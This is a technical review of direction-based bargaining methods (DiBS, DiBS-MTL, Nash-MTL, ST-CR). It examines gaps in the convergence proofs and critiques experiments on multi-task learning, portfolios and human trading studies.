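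Finally, DiBS satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives only in a restricted sense. Suppose the outcomes below 0.4 on the original line become unavailable. The earlier solution, 0.5, is still feasible, so independence requires the mediator to choose it again. But the removed outcomes include agent 1's preferred state, so agent 1's favourite is now 0.4, and DiBS returns the average of 0.4 and 1, which is 0.7.

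| Solution | Outcome on [0, 1] | Outcome on [0.4, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.5 | 0.565 |
| DiBS | 0.5 | 0.7 |

There is only one fixed point in each case, so the condition that Gupta and colleagues attach to the axiom is met. But 0.4 is on the boundary, which violates their general assumption that all Pareto optimal outcomes lie in the interior of the outcome space. If this assumption holds both before and after the removal, each agent's preferred state is an interior minimum of a convex cost. That makes it the lowest point of the cost anywhere, so the removal cannot have changed it. The theorem therefore applies only when every preferred state remains available after the removal, a restriction that Nash's axiom does not have.

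### A gap in the convergence proof

For costs that depend only on distance, convergence follows from the formula for the average. For other strongly convex costs, the proof is longer and one step is wrong.

Gupta and colleagues first replace the separate steps of DiBS with continuous motion. Let h(x) be the sum of the gradient directions, each multiplied by the distance to that agent's preferred state. The proposal then moves with velocity −h(x), and it stops where h(x) = 0. They measure the remaining imbalance between the agents by

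V(x) = ‖h(x)‖²,

and argue that V falls continuously until the proposal reaches a fixed point. A standard theorem on dynamical systems would then give convergence from any starting point. They also show that h changes at a limited rate, which allows them to carry the result over to small separate steps.

The proof that V falls requires uᵀJu to be positive for every non-zero vector u, where J is the matrix of derivatives of h. It checks this for each agent separately, but only for vectors parallel or perpendicular to the agent's gradient. A general vector is a sum of the two kinds, which produces a cross term that the proof leaves out. For example, p² − 10pq + q² is positive when exactly one of p and q is zero, but it equals −8 when both are 1.

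The earlier example with two issues shows that the cross term can be large enough to matter. Agent 1 has cost ½(x₁² + 100x₂²), and agent 2 has cost ½‖x − (0.707, 0.222)‖². Both are strongly convex and smooth. At the proposal (1, 0.01):

- Agent 1's gradient is (1, 1) and its distance from (0, 0) is almost exactly 1, so it contributes about (0.707, 0.707) to h.
- Agent 2's gradient is (0.293, −0.212), which already has the same length as the distance, so it contributes exactly that.
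- The total is h ≈ (1.000, 0.495), so V ≈ 1.245.

A DiBS step of size 0.01 moves the proposal to about (0.990, 0.005). Agent 1 cares so much about the second issue that this small change turns its gradient from (1, 1) to about (0.990, 0.505). Its preferred direction therefore shifts towards the first issue, on which agent 2 wants to move the same way. The new h is about (1.165, 0.233), and V has risen to about 1.411. V also rises along the continuous path, where its derivative at (1, 0.01) is about +12.7, so the step size is not the cause.

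This invalidates the proof but does not refute the theorem. From the same starting point, DiBS with steps of 0.01 still converges to (0.388, 0.003), because V rises only for a while before it falls. A different argument might prove that DiBS converges for all strongly convex and smooth costs, but until someone finds one, the claim is unproved.

The missing step also affects whether the fixed point is unique. If uᵀJu were always positive, h could not be zero at two different points, so DiBS would have only one fixed point in every strongly convex problem. Without that inequality, a problem might have several fixed points, and which one the mediator reaches could depend on the starting proposal. Gupta and colleagues' independence result requires a single fixed point, so the mediator would have to establish uniqueness separately.

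The proof that the proposals stay bounded has a smaller gap. It relies on the claim that, from any point on the boundary of a ball containing all the preferred states, every agent wants to move inwards. Convexity guarantees only that an agent's preferred direction is within 90° of the straight line to its preferred state. For example, take the disc of radius 1 around (0, 0) and an agent with cost ½(x₁² + 100(x₂ − 0.5)²), whose preferred state (0, 0.5) is inside the disc. At (0.995, 0.1), on the edge, the agent wants to move almost straight up, which takes the proposal out of the disc.

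For strongly convex and smooth costs, a larger ball solves the problem. If its radius is more than L/μ + 1 times the distance from its centre to the furthest preferred state, the combined pull at the boundary points inwards, and small enough steps keep the proposal inside. A fixed point then exists by Brouwer's theorem, since every continuous map from a ball to itself leaves some point unmoved. This repair does not extend to costs that are merely convex, although Gupta and colleagues also state the result for those costs.

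### Costs that are not convex

Many practical problems have nonconvex costs. An important example is multi-task learning, in which developers train one AI model to perform several tasks. Each task is an agent, its cost measures the model's error on that task, and the outcome is the model's parameter values. *Monotonic Transformation Invariant Multi-task Learning* (Murthy, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory of DiBS to this setting.

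They assume that the costs are differentiable and bounded below, that the preferred states and all Pareto stationary points lie in the interior of the outcome space, and that the proposals stay within a bounded region. They state that, if the step sizes satisfy the same two conditions as before, some subsequence of the proposals converges to a Pareto stationary point at which h = 0. An earlier theorem for a learning method based on the Nash solution gives a similar guarantee, but also requires the tasks' gradients to be linearly independent at points that are not Pareto stationary.

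Convergence of a subsequence is much weaker than convergence of the whole sequence. The sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, ... does not converge, even though every second term equals 0. The theorem would allow the proposals to come close to a Pareto stationary point infinitely often and move away each time. A mediator who stopped after a fixed number of rounds would have no guarantee about the current proposal.

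Even this weaker result has a faulty proof. The proposals are bounded, so they come arbitrarily close to some point x† infinitely often. Murthy and colleagues suppose that h(x†) is not zero and look for a contradiction. All steps near x† would then point in roughly the same direction. Since the step sizes have an infinite sum, proposals that eventually stayed near x† for good would move infinitely far in that direction, which is impossible in a bounded region. This part of the argument works if h is continuous.

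The other possibility is that the proposals leave the neighbourhood of x† and return infinitely often. Each departure moves them some distance in one direction, and the proof needs to show that the returns cannot cancel this movement. It assumes that every return takes at most some fixed number of steps, so that later returns, which have smaller steps, cover almost no distance. But each return must cover at least a certain distance, so the number of steps it needs grows without bound as the steps shrink. If the steps have lengths 1/k, a return over a distance of 0.1 takes about 105 steps when it starts at step 1,000 and about 105,000 when it starts at step 1,000,000.

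The proof also doesn't use any property of h specific to DiBS. Its conditions are also met by a rule that always moves the proposal at right angles to the line from the origin, with the same shrinking step sizes. Under this rule, the proposal circles the origin forever at a bounded distance, and h is not zero at any point it approaches. The proof therefore needs some further property of DiBS to be valid. It remains open whether DiBS itself can circle forever when costs are not convex.

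Continuity is a separate problem because an agent's preferred direction can change abruptly where the gradient of its cost is zero. With strongly convex costs, this happens only at the preferred state, where the distance is also zero, so the jump does not affect h. A nonconvex cost can have several low points, and the mediator uses only one of them as the preferred state, so h can jump at the others.

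Suppose agent 1's cost is (x² − 1)², which is lowest at both −1 and 1, and agent 2's cost is x². The mediator records 1 as agent 1's preferred state. If the proposal starts at 0.1, agent 1 pulls towards 1 with strength 1 − x and agent 2 pulls towards 0 with strength x, so DiBS settles at 0.5. If the proposal starts at −0.1, agent 1 pulls towards −1, but DiBS still sets the strength of that pull by the proposal's distance from 1. Agent 1's pull is therefore always exactly 1 stronger than agent 2's, and with small, shrinking steps the proposal converges to −1.

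Agent 1 then gets one of its two favourite outcomes, while agent 2's cost is 1, compared with 0.25 at 0.5. The outcome is Pareto stationary, but only because agent 1's gradient is zero there. Agent 1 therefore exerts no pull at −1, while agent 2 still pulls towards 0 with strength 1, so h is not zero. The example satisfies all the theorem's assumptions, so the claim that the limit satisfies h = 0 is false as stated. The example does not refute the claim that the limit is Pareto stationary.

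In an appendix, Murthy and colleagues modify the algorithm to try to remove the assumption that the proposals stay bounded. Inside a large ball, the modified algorithm is ordinary DiBS. Far outside the ball, the mediator ignores the agents and moves the proposal back towards the centre. In between, the mediator mixes the two rules and adds an oscillating term so that the proposal cannot come to rest there. This keeps the modified algorithm's proposals bounded, but it does not show that the original algorithm's proposals are bounded. It also does not rule out that the proposals keep returning to the mixed region without coming to rest, which the theorem would have to exclude.

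The algorithm that Murthy and colleagues use for training, DiBS-MTL, departs further from DiBS. Finding each task's preferred parameters would mean training a separate model for every task, so DiBS-MTL instead uses a linear approximation of the cost to find the best point for each task within a small ball around the current parameters. These points are all equally far from the current parameters. If the algorithm takes one bargaining step before choosing new points, the distances have no effect and the update is the sum of the unit directions towards them.

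An example from Murthy and colleagues shows how DiBS and DiBS-MTL differ. Two tasks have costs x² + (y − 1)² and x² + (y + 1)², and the search starts at (0, 0.9), close to the first task's favourite. They point out that a competing method, IMTL-G, may stop there, whereas DiBS moves to the balanced point (0, 0), because it returns the average of the two favourites, (0, 1) and (0, −1). But DiBS-MTL stays at (0, 0.9) however many bargaining steps it takes, just as the simple rule stays at 0.9 on the line. The two unit directions at that point are opposite and the two local favourites are equally far away, so the pulls cancel.

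## Experiments with direction-based bargaining

The gaps in the convergence proofs make simulations of DiBS more important, especially when costs are nonconvex. In experiments, its developers have used it to arrange agents in a plane, choose a shared portfolio and train one AI model on several tasks.

### Ten agents in a plane

In the first test by Gupta and colleagues, the mediator places ten agents in a 10-by-10 square, so an outcome consists of 20 coordinates. The odd-numbered agents form one group and the even-numbered agents form the other. An agent's utility is highest when it is at the centre of the square, about 0.55 from every member of its own group and 2.75 from every member of the other. The ten agents cannot all have this at once. Their cost functions are nonconvex, so the convergence theorem does not apply.

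The agents started on a circle of radius 3 around the centre. DiBS used only directions and preferred states, while the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky methods used the full costs. Gupta and colleagues considered all three formations reasonable. DiBS kept the agents slightly closer to the centre, and the other two methods clustered each group slightly more tightly. Gupta and colleagues compared the formations by eye, without a numerical measure of fairness.

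They then replaced each odd agent's cost ℓ with its signed square, sign(ℓ)ℓ². All costs in this problem are negative, so a utility of u becomes u² and the agent's ranking of outcomes stays the same. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky formations changed completely and favoured the odd agents, while the DiBS formation did not change.

Because every agent's disagreement utility is 0, squaring the odd agents' utilities has the same effect on the Nash product as including each odd agent twice. Under the exact Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, if the odd agents get 90% of their largest possible utility on the original scale, the even agents get 81% of theirs.

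However, Gupta and colleagues only approximated the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, using a penalised objective that adds up the agents' improvements and subtracts a penalty for differences between them. The penalty discourages unequal improvements but does not rule them out. They also don't mention dividing each improvement by the agent's largest possible improvement. The division makes no difference at first, because all ten agents have the same maximum. After the squaring, an odd-numbered agent's improvement is at least 86 in every formation and an even-numbered agent's is at most 15, so no formation can make the undivided improvements equal. If the baseline used undivided improvements, part of its shift came from the objective and not from the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

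The invariance theorem already guarantees that DiBS returns the same formation, so the test confirms that the code works but adds no evidence for the theorem. The test also doesn't examine how the mediator's choice of preferred states affects the result. An agent's ideal formation remains ideal if the other agents rotate around that agent, so each agent has infinitely many preferred states. The mediator has to pick one for each agent in advance, and a different pick could change the outcome.

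### Shared portfolios

The second test examines how well DiBS works when the mediator must estimate directions from comparisons. A group of investors shares a fund, and the mediator decides what fraction of it to put into each stock. Each investor wants to minimize the variance of the portfolio's returns minus λ times its expected return, where λ is a random number between 0 and 0.1. The investors estimate risk and return from real share prices over periods ranging from five days to eight years, so they prefer different portfolios.

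Gupta and colleagues sampled 100 scenarios for each of 5, 10, 20 and 50 stocks. The main test had ten investors, and further tests had two, three and five. In each scenario they ran DiBS with exact directions and with directions estimated by the Sign-OPT method of averaging random changes. The estimator could make 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 comparisons per investor at every step. Their measure of relative error is

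‖x_dir − x_comp‖ / ‖x_dir − x₀‖,

where x₀ is the starting portfolio, x_dir is the result with exact directions and x_comp is the result with comparisons. If x_dir is 0.4 away from the start and x_comp ends 0.1 away from x_dir, the relative error is 0.25. A mediator who never moved from the starting portfolio would score exactly 1.

The error fell with more comparisons and was larger with more stocks. The median error stayed below 1 even when the estimator made far fewer comparisons than there were stocks, so in at least half of the scenarios the mediator ended closer to the exact DiBS portfolio than it began. This is a weak standard, but it is still surprising that one comparison per step is enough to meet it. The table shows the error of random changes for 50 stocks, calculated with the earlier formula.

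| Comparisons per step | Typical error in direction | Comparisons per investor over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.5° | 1,000 |
| 10 | 70.2° | 10,000 |
| 100 | 41.3° | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 15.5° | 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 5.0° | 10,000,000 |

A direction estimated from one comparison is almost perpendicular to the true one. But the errors at different steps are random and partly cancel, while the small components in the right direction add up. The algorithm could take up to 1,000 steps, which gave it time to make progress. The comparison budget covers only the directions, so a mediator would need to ask more questions to find each investor's preferred portfolio.

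Relative error measures how close the mediator's portfolio is to the one DiBS chooses, but not how fair it is. If DiBS chose a portfolio that was terrible for one investor, a mediator who chose the same portfolio would still have an error of zero. Gupta and colleagues do not report how much each investor gained or lost.

The stopping rule also complicates the measure. Whenever a step would make a holding negative, the algorithm divides the step size by ten, and it stops once the step size falls below 10⁻¹². If the investors' combined directions keep reducing one stock until its share is almost zero, further steps would make it negative, so the algorithm may stop while the other holdings are still out of balance. In that case x_dir is not a DiBS solution, and the relative error only compares two points where the algorithm stopped.

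### How tasks become agents

In multi-task learning, a change to the shared parameters that helps one task can harm another. *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game* (Navon, Shamsian et al., 2022) treats each parameter update as a separate bargaining problem. The agents are again the tasks, but an outcome is now a small change Δ to the parameters, of length at most ε. If there is no agreement, the parameters stay the same. If gᵢ is the gradient of task i's loss, the task's utility is −gᵢ·Δ, the predicted fall in its loss.

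Their algorithm, Nash-MTL, chooses the change that maximises the product of these utilities. It points in the direction −Σᵢ wᵢgᵢ, where the positive weights satisfy

wᵢ (gᵢ · Σⱼ wⱼgⱼ) = 1 for every task i.

A task gets a smaller weight if the other tasks' gradients already help it, and a larger one if they work against it.

In Nash-MTL, multiplying a task's gradient by 10 divides its weight by 10, so the update stays the same. In the tests below, therefore, transforming a loss by a function with a positive derivative cannot change an exact Nash-MTL update, because it only changes the length of the loss's gradient. As with gradual agendas, each step is so small that any smooth transformation is almost affine over it. This gives Nash-MTL an invariance that the Nash solution of the whole problem lacks.

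Murthy, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *DIBS-MTL*, the first version of their 2026 paper, apply DiBS to the same small bargaining problem. Let uᵢ be task i's gradient scaled to length one. The task's favourite change is −εuᵢ, the longest permitted step straight down its own slope. The multi-step version of DiBS-MTL starts from Δ = 0 and repeats

Δₖ₊₁ = Δₖ − αₖ Σᵢ ‖Δₖ + εuᵢ‖ uᵢ.

With a single step, every distance is ε and the update is the unweighted sum of unit directions, −ε Σᵢ uᵢ, up to a constant factor that the learning rate absorbs.

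With two tasks, taking more steps does not restore the balancing. The change −c(u₁ + u₂) is equally far from both favourites for any c, so the tasks keep equal weights, and each step lengthens the update without changing its direction. If the tasks are exactly opposed, Δ stays at zero. Starting the bargaining elsewhere would not help, because at Δ = cu₁ the pulls add up to −2cu₁, which moves the proposal back towards zero.

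DiBS-MTL measures distances only within a tiny ball, so it cannot detect when one task is nearly perfect and another is far from its best.

For two tasks, Nash-MTL also gives the unit directions equal weight, as Navon and colleagues point out. The two methods then move in the same direction and differ only in step length. With three or more tasks, they can move in different directions. Suppose tasks 1 and 2 have almost the same gradient direction and task 3's is perpendicular to it. The sum of unit directions gives the shared direction twice as much weight as task 3's direction, while Nash-MTL gives it about 1.4 times as much.

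### The two-objective problem

Murthy and colleagues first compared the methods on a standard test problem with two parameters and two nonconvex losses, whose gradients differ greatly in size. DiBS-MTL reached balanced Pareto optimal points from every starting point. After they replaced the first loss ℓ with sign(ℓ)ℓ⁴, DiBS-MTL reached the same points, but Nash-MTL and four other methods, including adding the losses, moved to outcomes that favoured the first task.

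An exact Nash-MTL update is as invariant as a DiBS-MTL update and, with two tasks, has the same direction. The shift must therefore come from the way the experiment implemented Nash-MTL, and it does not show that Nash bargaining is less robust here than DiBS. Navon and colleagues compute the weights with an approximate numerical method, and where ℓ = −10 the distortion makes the gradient 4,000 times as long, which may be too much for the approximation. Another method in the 2026 version, IMTL-G, also shifted, although Murthy and colleagues acknowledge that in principle it can be invariant to such distortions. DiBS-MTL has the advantage of numerical stability because it only has to divide each gradient by its length, but this does not make DiBS a better bargaining solution.

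### Robot control with distorted rewards

Meta-World MT10 consists of ten tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a window or inserting a peg. Murthy and colleagues trained one control model on all ten, first with the standard rewards and then with one task's reward r distorted. The distorted reward was sign(r)r⁴ for reaching, eʳ for opening the window or (5 + r)⁴ for inserting the peg. The first of three baselines minimized the sum of the losses. The second, uncertainty weighting, gives less weight to tasks with noisier predictions, and the third, FAMO, adjusts the weights to help the task that is improving least. The table gives the fraction of tasks completed, averaged over ten runs, with standard errors.

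| Method | Standard rewards | Reach distorted | Window distorted | Peg distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiBS-MTL | 0.89 ± 0.02 | 0.85 ± 0.02 | 0.92 ± 0.03 | 0.70 ± 0.04 |
| FAMO | 0.92 ± 0.02 | 0.70 ± 0.08 | 0.83 ± 0.03 | 0.57 ± 0.07 |
| Sum of losses | 0.85 ± 0.04 | 0.48 ± 0.04 | 0.20 ± 0.03 | 0.23 ± 0.03 |
| Uncertainty weighting | 0.83 ± 0.03 | 0.65 ± 0.08 | training failed | 0.42 ± 0.07 |

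These results are more informative than the earlier distortion tests because the invariance theorem does not guarantee them. The robot collects rewards over many moments, and distorting each reward can change which behaviour has the highest total. For example, rewards of 0 and 3 add up to less than 2 and 2, but raising each reward to the fourth power makes the totals 81 and 32. DiBS-MTL performed worse when the peg reward was distorted, but it had the highest average in all three distorted tests. Its lead over the sum of losses is far too large to be chance, but its lead over FAMO is only about two standard errors in each test. The table also reports each method's best checkpoint, which tends to favour methods with erratic results.

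Murthy and colleagues left Nash-MTL, the most relevant rival, out of this comparison because it took too long to run. Navon and colleagues had reported a success rate of 0.91 for Nash-MTL in their tests with the standard rewards, at 40.7 seconds per episode. When they recalculated the weights only every 100 steps, the time fell to 7.9 seconds and the success rate to 0.87. Running this faster version with distorted rewards would help show whether the robustness is specific to DiBS-MTL or comes from ignoring the lengths of the gradients, which both methods do.

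### Images and molecules

Three other benchmarks use ordinary supervised learning, without distorted losses. NYU-v2 contains 1,449 indoor scenes, for which a model must label objects, estimate depth and predict the orientation of surfaces. Cityscapes contains 5,000 street scenes, for which a model must label objects and estimate depth. Each score below is the average percentage by which a method does worse than models trained separately for each task, so lower is better and a negative score means that joint training helped. The MGDA baseline uses the shortest weighted average of the gradients.

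| Method | NYU-v2 | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|
| DiBS-MTL, one step | −4.11 | 29.10 |
| Nash-MTL | −3.98 | 25.30 |
| FAMO | −3.82 | 18.51 |
| MGDA | −0.69 | 20.03 |
| Sum of losses | 3.06 | 87.64 |
| Uncertainty weighting | 3.77 | 34.41 |

On NYU-v2, DiBS-MTL has the best score, but it leads Nash-MTL by only 0.13 percentage points, averaged over three runs. That is too small to show which method is better, and Nash-MTL has the better average rank across the individual measures. DiBS-MTL does better than separate models on objects and depth, and slightly worse on surfaces.

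On Cityscapes, DiBS-MTL's score improved to 25.27 with five bargaining steps and 23.34 with ten. But Cityscapes has only two tasks, so by the formulas above, all of these versions and Nash-MTL should choose the same direction from the same parameters. The differences between their scores must come from the lengths of the updates, numerical approximation or chance. The best method, LDC, scored 12.93, although it used a different network architecture.

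The reruns of Nash-MTL also differ widely from the original results. Navon and colleagues reported a score of 6.82 on Cityscapes, compared with 25.30 in the rerun. Most of the gap comes from one measure, the relative error in depth. Both papers use the same figures for the separate models, but Murthy and colleagues trained the joint models for 300 passes through the data instead of 200. Murthy and colleagues' scores are therefore better for comparing the retrained methods with one another than for judging how much worse joint models perform than separate ones.

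The results differ similarly on QM9, where the 11 tasks are to predict different properties of about 130,000 molecules. Nash-MTL scored 62.0 in the original paper and 165.12 in the rerun. The original experiment also included a simple baseline that adds the logarithms of the losses, so their units don't matter. This baseline scored 77.8, compared with 177.6 for adding the losses themselves, so it achieved most of Nash-MTL's improvement without bargaining.

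One-step DiBS-MTL is often faster than Nash-MTL because it does not have to solve for weights. It trained in 819 minutes on NYU-v2, compared with 1,031 for Nash-MTL, and in 482 minutes on Cityscapes, compared with 598. On QM9 it was slightly slower, at 1,705 minutes compared with 1,699. With ten bargaining steps, DiBS-MTL was slower than Nash-MTL on all three datasets.

### Missing tests

No one appears to have independently replicated any of the DiBS experiments, and the two papers that report them have the same five authors. Every agent in the experiments was a formula or a training task, so none could misstate its preferred state to move the outcome in its favor.

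The experiments had no human participants. The simulated investors' answers were always consistent and unaffected by fatigue, though even the smallest budget in the portfolio test could require 1,000 comparisons from each investor.

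## Searching for agreement through accepted and rejected proposals

DiBS can move a proposal in a direction that one of the agents dislikes. A mediator can prevent this by keeping a change only if every agent accepts it. This also makes the questions easier, since each agent only has to say whether the new proposal is better than the current one.

### The single negotiating text

Howard Raiffa, one of the founders of decision analysis, described this approach in a 1982 book on negotiation. *Negotiating Complex Contracts* (Klein, Faratin and colleagues, 2003) summarises it as a cycle in which a mediator writes a complete draft agreement, the parties criticise it, and the mediator revises it. The cycle repeats until the draft is good enough for both.

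American negotiators used a single draft in this way at Camp David in 1978. According to the U.S. State Department's *Draft Summary of Meetings*, they discussed a new draft with the Israeli delegation from 9.30 pm on 10 September until 3 am, and changed some of it to meet Israeli objections. Later that morning, President Carter went through the revised draft with President Sadat of Egypt.

In the version that Klein and colleagues simulate, the agents vote on each new draft. If both accept it, it replaces the current draft. Otherwise the mediator keeps the current draft and tries a different change.

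Both agents prefer each accepted draft to the one before, so neither can end up worse off than under the first draft. The result is therefore individually rational if the first draft is the disagreement outcome, but with an arbitrary first draft, an agent may still do worse than it would without an agreement.

The rule also lets each agent veto any improvement for the other. In the line example, the mediator can therefore never replace its first draft, however much that draft favors one agent.

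The search can also stop at a draft when another would be better for both sides. Suppose an extra percentage point of pay raises a union's utility by 3 and lowers the employer's by 2, while removing a day of holiday raises the employer's utility by 3 and lowers the union's by 2. If the mediator changes one clause at a time, the employer rejects the pay increase and the union rejects the holiday cut, although the two changes together would raise each side's utility by 1.

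### Joint gains from preferred directions

When the issues are continuous, the mediator can use preferred directions to find a package that both agents will accept. Ehtamo, Verkama and Hämäläinen (1999), in *How to Select Fair Improving Directions in a Negotiation Model*, proposed such a method for two parties. Ehtamo, Kettunen and Hämäläinen (2001), in *Searching for Joint Gains in Multi-Party Negotiations*, extended it to larger groups. Ehtamo, Hämäläinen and Koskinen, in *An E-learning Module on Negotiation Analysis*, describe it as a mathematical form of Raiffa's procedure. The mediator repeats three steps:

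1. Find each party's preferred direction from the current draft by asking which of two points it prefers.
2. Choose a compromise direction. With two parties, this is the direction that bisects the angle between their preferred directions.
3. Ask more comparison queries to find a new draft along the compromise direction that both parties prefer to the current one.

To see why the bisector works, let v¹ and v² be the preferred directions, each of length one, and let θ be the angle between them. The bisector points along v¹ + v². For agent 1,

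v¹ · (v¹ + v²) = 1 + cos θ,

and the result for agent 2 is the same. This is positive unless θ is 180°, so a small enough step along the bisector benefits both agents. If θ is 180°, the agents want exactly opposite changes, and the draft is Pareto stationary.

Suppose each agent's cost is its squared distance from its preferred state, which is (0, 0) for agent 1 and (1, 0) for agent 2. The first draft is (0, 1). Agent 1's favourite point along the bisector is (0.354, 0.146), and agent 2's is farther along. If the mediator proposes the nearer point, both agents accept. Repeating the steps leads to about (0.36, 0), which reduces agent 1's cost from 1 to 0.13 and agent 2's from 2 to 0.40.

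If the first draft is (1, 1) instead, the same procedure ends at about (0.64, 0). DiBS would return (0.5, 0) from either draft. Ehtamo and colleagues use the procedure's dependence on the first draft to give the parties a range of Pareto optimal outcomes, by starting from several drafts. The parties still have to agree on one of these outcomes.

With more than two agents, the sum of the unit directions may no longer benefit everyone. Suppose agents 1 and 2 both want to move at 0°, and agent 3 wants to move at 150°. The sum points at about 24°, which is 126° from agent 3's preferred direction, so agent 3 refuses. But a move at 75° would benefit all three.

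One alternative is a direction at the same angle to every agent's preferred direction. *Follow the bisector* (Katrutsa, Merkulov and colleagues, 2020) uses such a direction to minimise several losses at once. With two issues, however, no direction is at the same angle to three different directions. Another option is the shortest weighted average of the agents' unit directions, which benefits everyone whenever any change can do so. In the example it points at 75°, so agents 1 and 2 together have no more influence than agent 3 alone.

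Unanimity also becomes harder to reach as the group grows. If k agents have independent random preferred directions over two issues, the probability that some small change benefits them all is k/2ᵏ⁻¹, which is 75% for three agents and about 2% for ten. With more issues, such a change is more likely to exist.

### Trading without a mediator

Murthy and colleagues' method, Sequential Trading with Cone Refinements (ST-CR), is for two agents who trade directly with each other. Agent A makes all the offers, and agent B accepts any offer that does not make it worse off. A knows its own utility and what each agent holds, but not B's utility. A has a stake in the outcome and offers only trades that benefit itself, so there is no neutral mediator.

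Agent A first repeats the last trade that B accepted, since B's preferences have probably not changed much. If B refuses, A proposes a change in one category of goods at a time. For example, if A wants more apples and B refuses to give any up for nothing, A infers that B values apples too. Once B has refused a change in every category, A knows roughly which goods B wants more or less of. A represents the possible directions of B's utility gradient as a cone.

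A then narrows the cone in rounds, as in Karabag and colleagues' method. With n categories, A makes up to n − 1 offers per round, all perpendicular to the cone's axis, and each refusal halves the cone. As soon as B accepts an offer, the two trade and A starts again from the new allocation.

The table applies these rules to a small example. A values an apple at 3 pears and B values it at 2, so both would gain if B gave A an apple for between 2 and 3 pears. Both utilities are linear, and every offer has length 1.

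| Offer | A receives | A gives | B's answer | What A learns about B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 apple | nothing | no | B values apples |
| 2 | 1 pear | nothing | no | B values pears |
| 3 | 0.71 apples | 0.71 pears | no | An apple is worth more than 1 pear |
| 4 | 1 pear | nothing | no | Nothing new |
| 5 | 0.50 apples | 0.87 pears | no | An apple is worth more than 1.7 pears |
| 6 | 1.00 pears | 0.10 apples | no | An apple is worth less than 10 pears |
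| 7 | 0.44 apples | 0.90 pears | yes | An apple is worth at most 2.05 pears |

The fourth offer is wasted because the circular cone includes directions that earlier answers had already ruled out. The final trade benefits both agents, but A's gain is worth 0.41 pears and B's only 0.02, so A gets about 95% of the joint gain.

### The certificate of near-optimality

If B keeps refusing, A can eventually conclude that little is left to gain. The angle γ between the cone's axis and its edge starts at 90°. After each round of n − 1 refusals, A multiplies sin γ by √(1 − 1/(2n)). This is a smaller reduction than in the original cone method, because a refusal may mean only that the offer was too large.

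A's own gradient also lies in the cone, because A wanted every trade that B refused. The angle between the two gradients is therefore at most 2γ. If this angle is small, both agents value the goods in almost the same proportions, so no exchange can benefit both of them by much. For concave utilities, Murthy and colleagues show that every feasible trade gives at least one agent a gain of no more than

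ε = Lδ sin 2γ,

where L is the steepest possible slope of the utility and δ is the size of the largest feasible trade. With three categories, 43 refusals in a row reduce ε to about 0.32Lδ. Reducing it below 0.01Lδ takes 121 refusals.

This bound holds unless B is already so close to its preferred state that its refusals mislead A. The theorem counts that case as near-optimal too, but its definition of "close" is very loose. If B's utility is minus the squared distance from its target, the theorem's formula guarantees only that B is within about 200 offer lengths of the target after 43 refusals with three categories. After 121 refusals, that limit rises to about 7,000, because a narrower cone leaves less room for error. The certificate is therefore informative only if the offers are tiny compared with the amounts at stake.

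Another theorem establishes that, under certain conditions, a long series of accepted trades converges to a weakly Pareto optimal allocation, meaning one that no trade can improve for both agents. But the proof shows that one agent's gradient shrinks to zero, so the theorem covers only negotiations in which one agent ends up with exactly what it wants.

### Simulations and a user study

Murthy and colleagues tested ST-CR on 500 random scenarios per setting, with quadratic utilities and three or five categories. Each agent began with 100 units of each good. One baseline made random offers, with variants that reused the last accepted trade. The other, the greedy concession algorithm, kept estimates of B's preferences and chose the offers with the highest expected utility for A.

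With three goods and whole-number trades, ST-CR needed fewer offers to reach a similar total gain. Its lead was larger when the agents competed for the same goods. But plain random search eventually overtook it in total gain, and the greedy algorithm eventually earned more for A. With five goods, all the methods did worse, although ST-CR's lead grew.

In the user study, people recruited online traded three kinds of fruit with a computer for up to ten minutes. Each side began with 50 units of each fruit. Participants chose a target allocation and earned a bonus for getting closer to it, but the algorithms had no access to the target. A language model translated typed replies and counteroffers into a form the algorithms could use, but did not choose any offers.

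Murthy and colleagues grouped the 145 sessions by the angle between the changes that the participant and the computer wanted. In the table, goals less than 60° apart are "similar" and goals more than 120° apart are "opposite". The total gain adds the computer's utility gain to the participant's, which they measured by squared distance from the target.

| Average result | ST-CR | Greedy | Random |
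|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 49 | 43 | 53 |
| Offers made | 28.3 | 18.0 | 22.6 |
| Offers accepted | 10.0 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| Seconds per accepted trade | 38 | 70 | 62 |
| Total gain, similar goals | −454 | −901 | −491 |
| Total gain, goals in between | 568 | 543 | 327 |
| Total gain, opposite goals | 1,368 | 1,317 | 1,634 |
| Harmful trades accepted, similar goals | 67% | 94% | 92% |
| Harmful trades accepted, goals in between | 32% | 55% | 43% |
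| Harmful trades accepted, opposite goals | 31% | 23% | 11% |

ST-CR clearly led to more trades, but the evidence that it led to better outcomes is weak. Only 22 sessions involved similar goals, and ST-CR's lead over random offers in those sessions was 37 points, far smaller than its standard error of about 260. Random offers did best when the goals were opposite. Murthy and colleagues expected ST-CR to be weaker in that case, because many trades benefit both sides and offers perpendicular to the cone's axis tend to miss the best ones.

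The harmful trades are a more basic problem. The computer offered only trades that it expected to benefit from, so when the total gain was negative, the participants must have lost more than the computer gained. Either they accepted trades that moved them further from what they wanted, or the squared distance did not measure what they wanted. If people accept trades that hurt them, requiring their consent does not guarantee an individually rational outcome.

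### Accepting temporary losses

Small improvements can also lead to a dead end when the value of one clause depends on another. Klein and colleagues simulated contracts with 100 optional clauses, which gives about 10³⁰ possible contracts. For every pair of clauses, each agent had a random value between −1 and 1 for including both. The mediator started from a random contract and changed one clause at a time.

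Klein and colleagues compared two kinds of agent. A hill-climber accepts a change only if it is an improvement. An annealer also accepts a loss of size s with probability

e^(−s/T),

where T, the "temperature", falls over time. For example, it accepts a loss of 2 with a probability of 61% when T = 4, but only 2% when T = 0.5. Early losses allow it to leave a mediocre contract and find a better one later. The table gives the results as fractions of the best possible value.

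| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Total utility | Agent 1's utility | Agent 2's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill-climber | Hill-climber | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Hill-climber | Annealer | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| Annealer | Annealer | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

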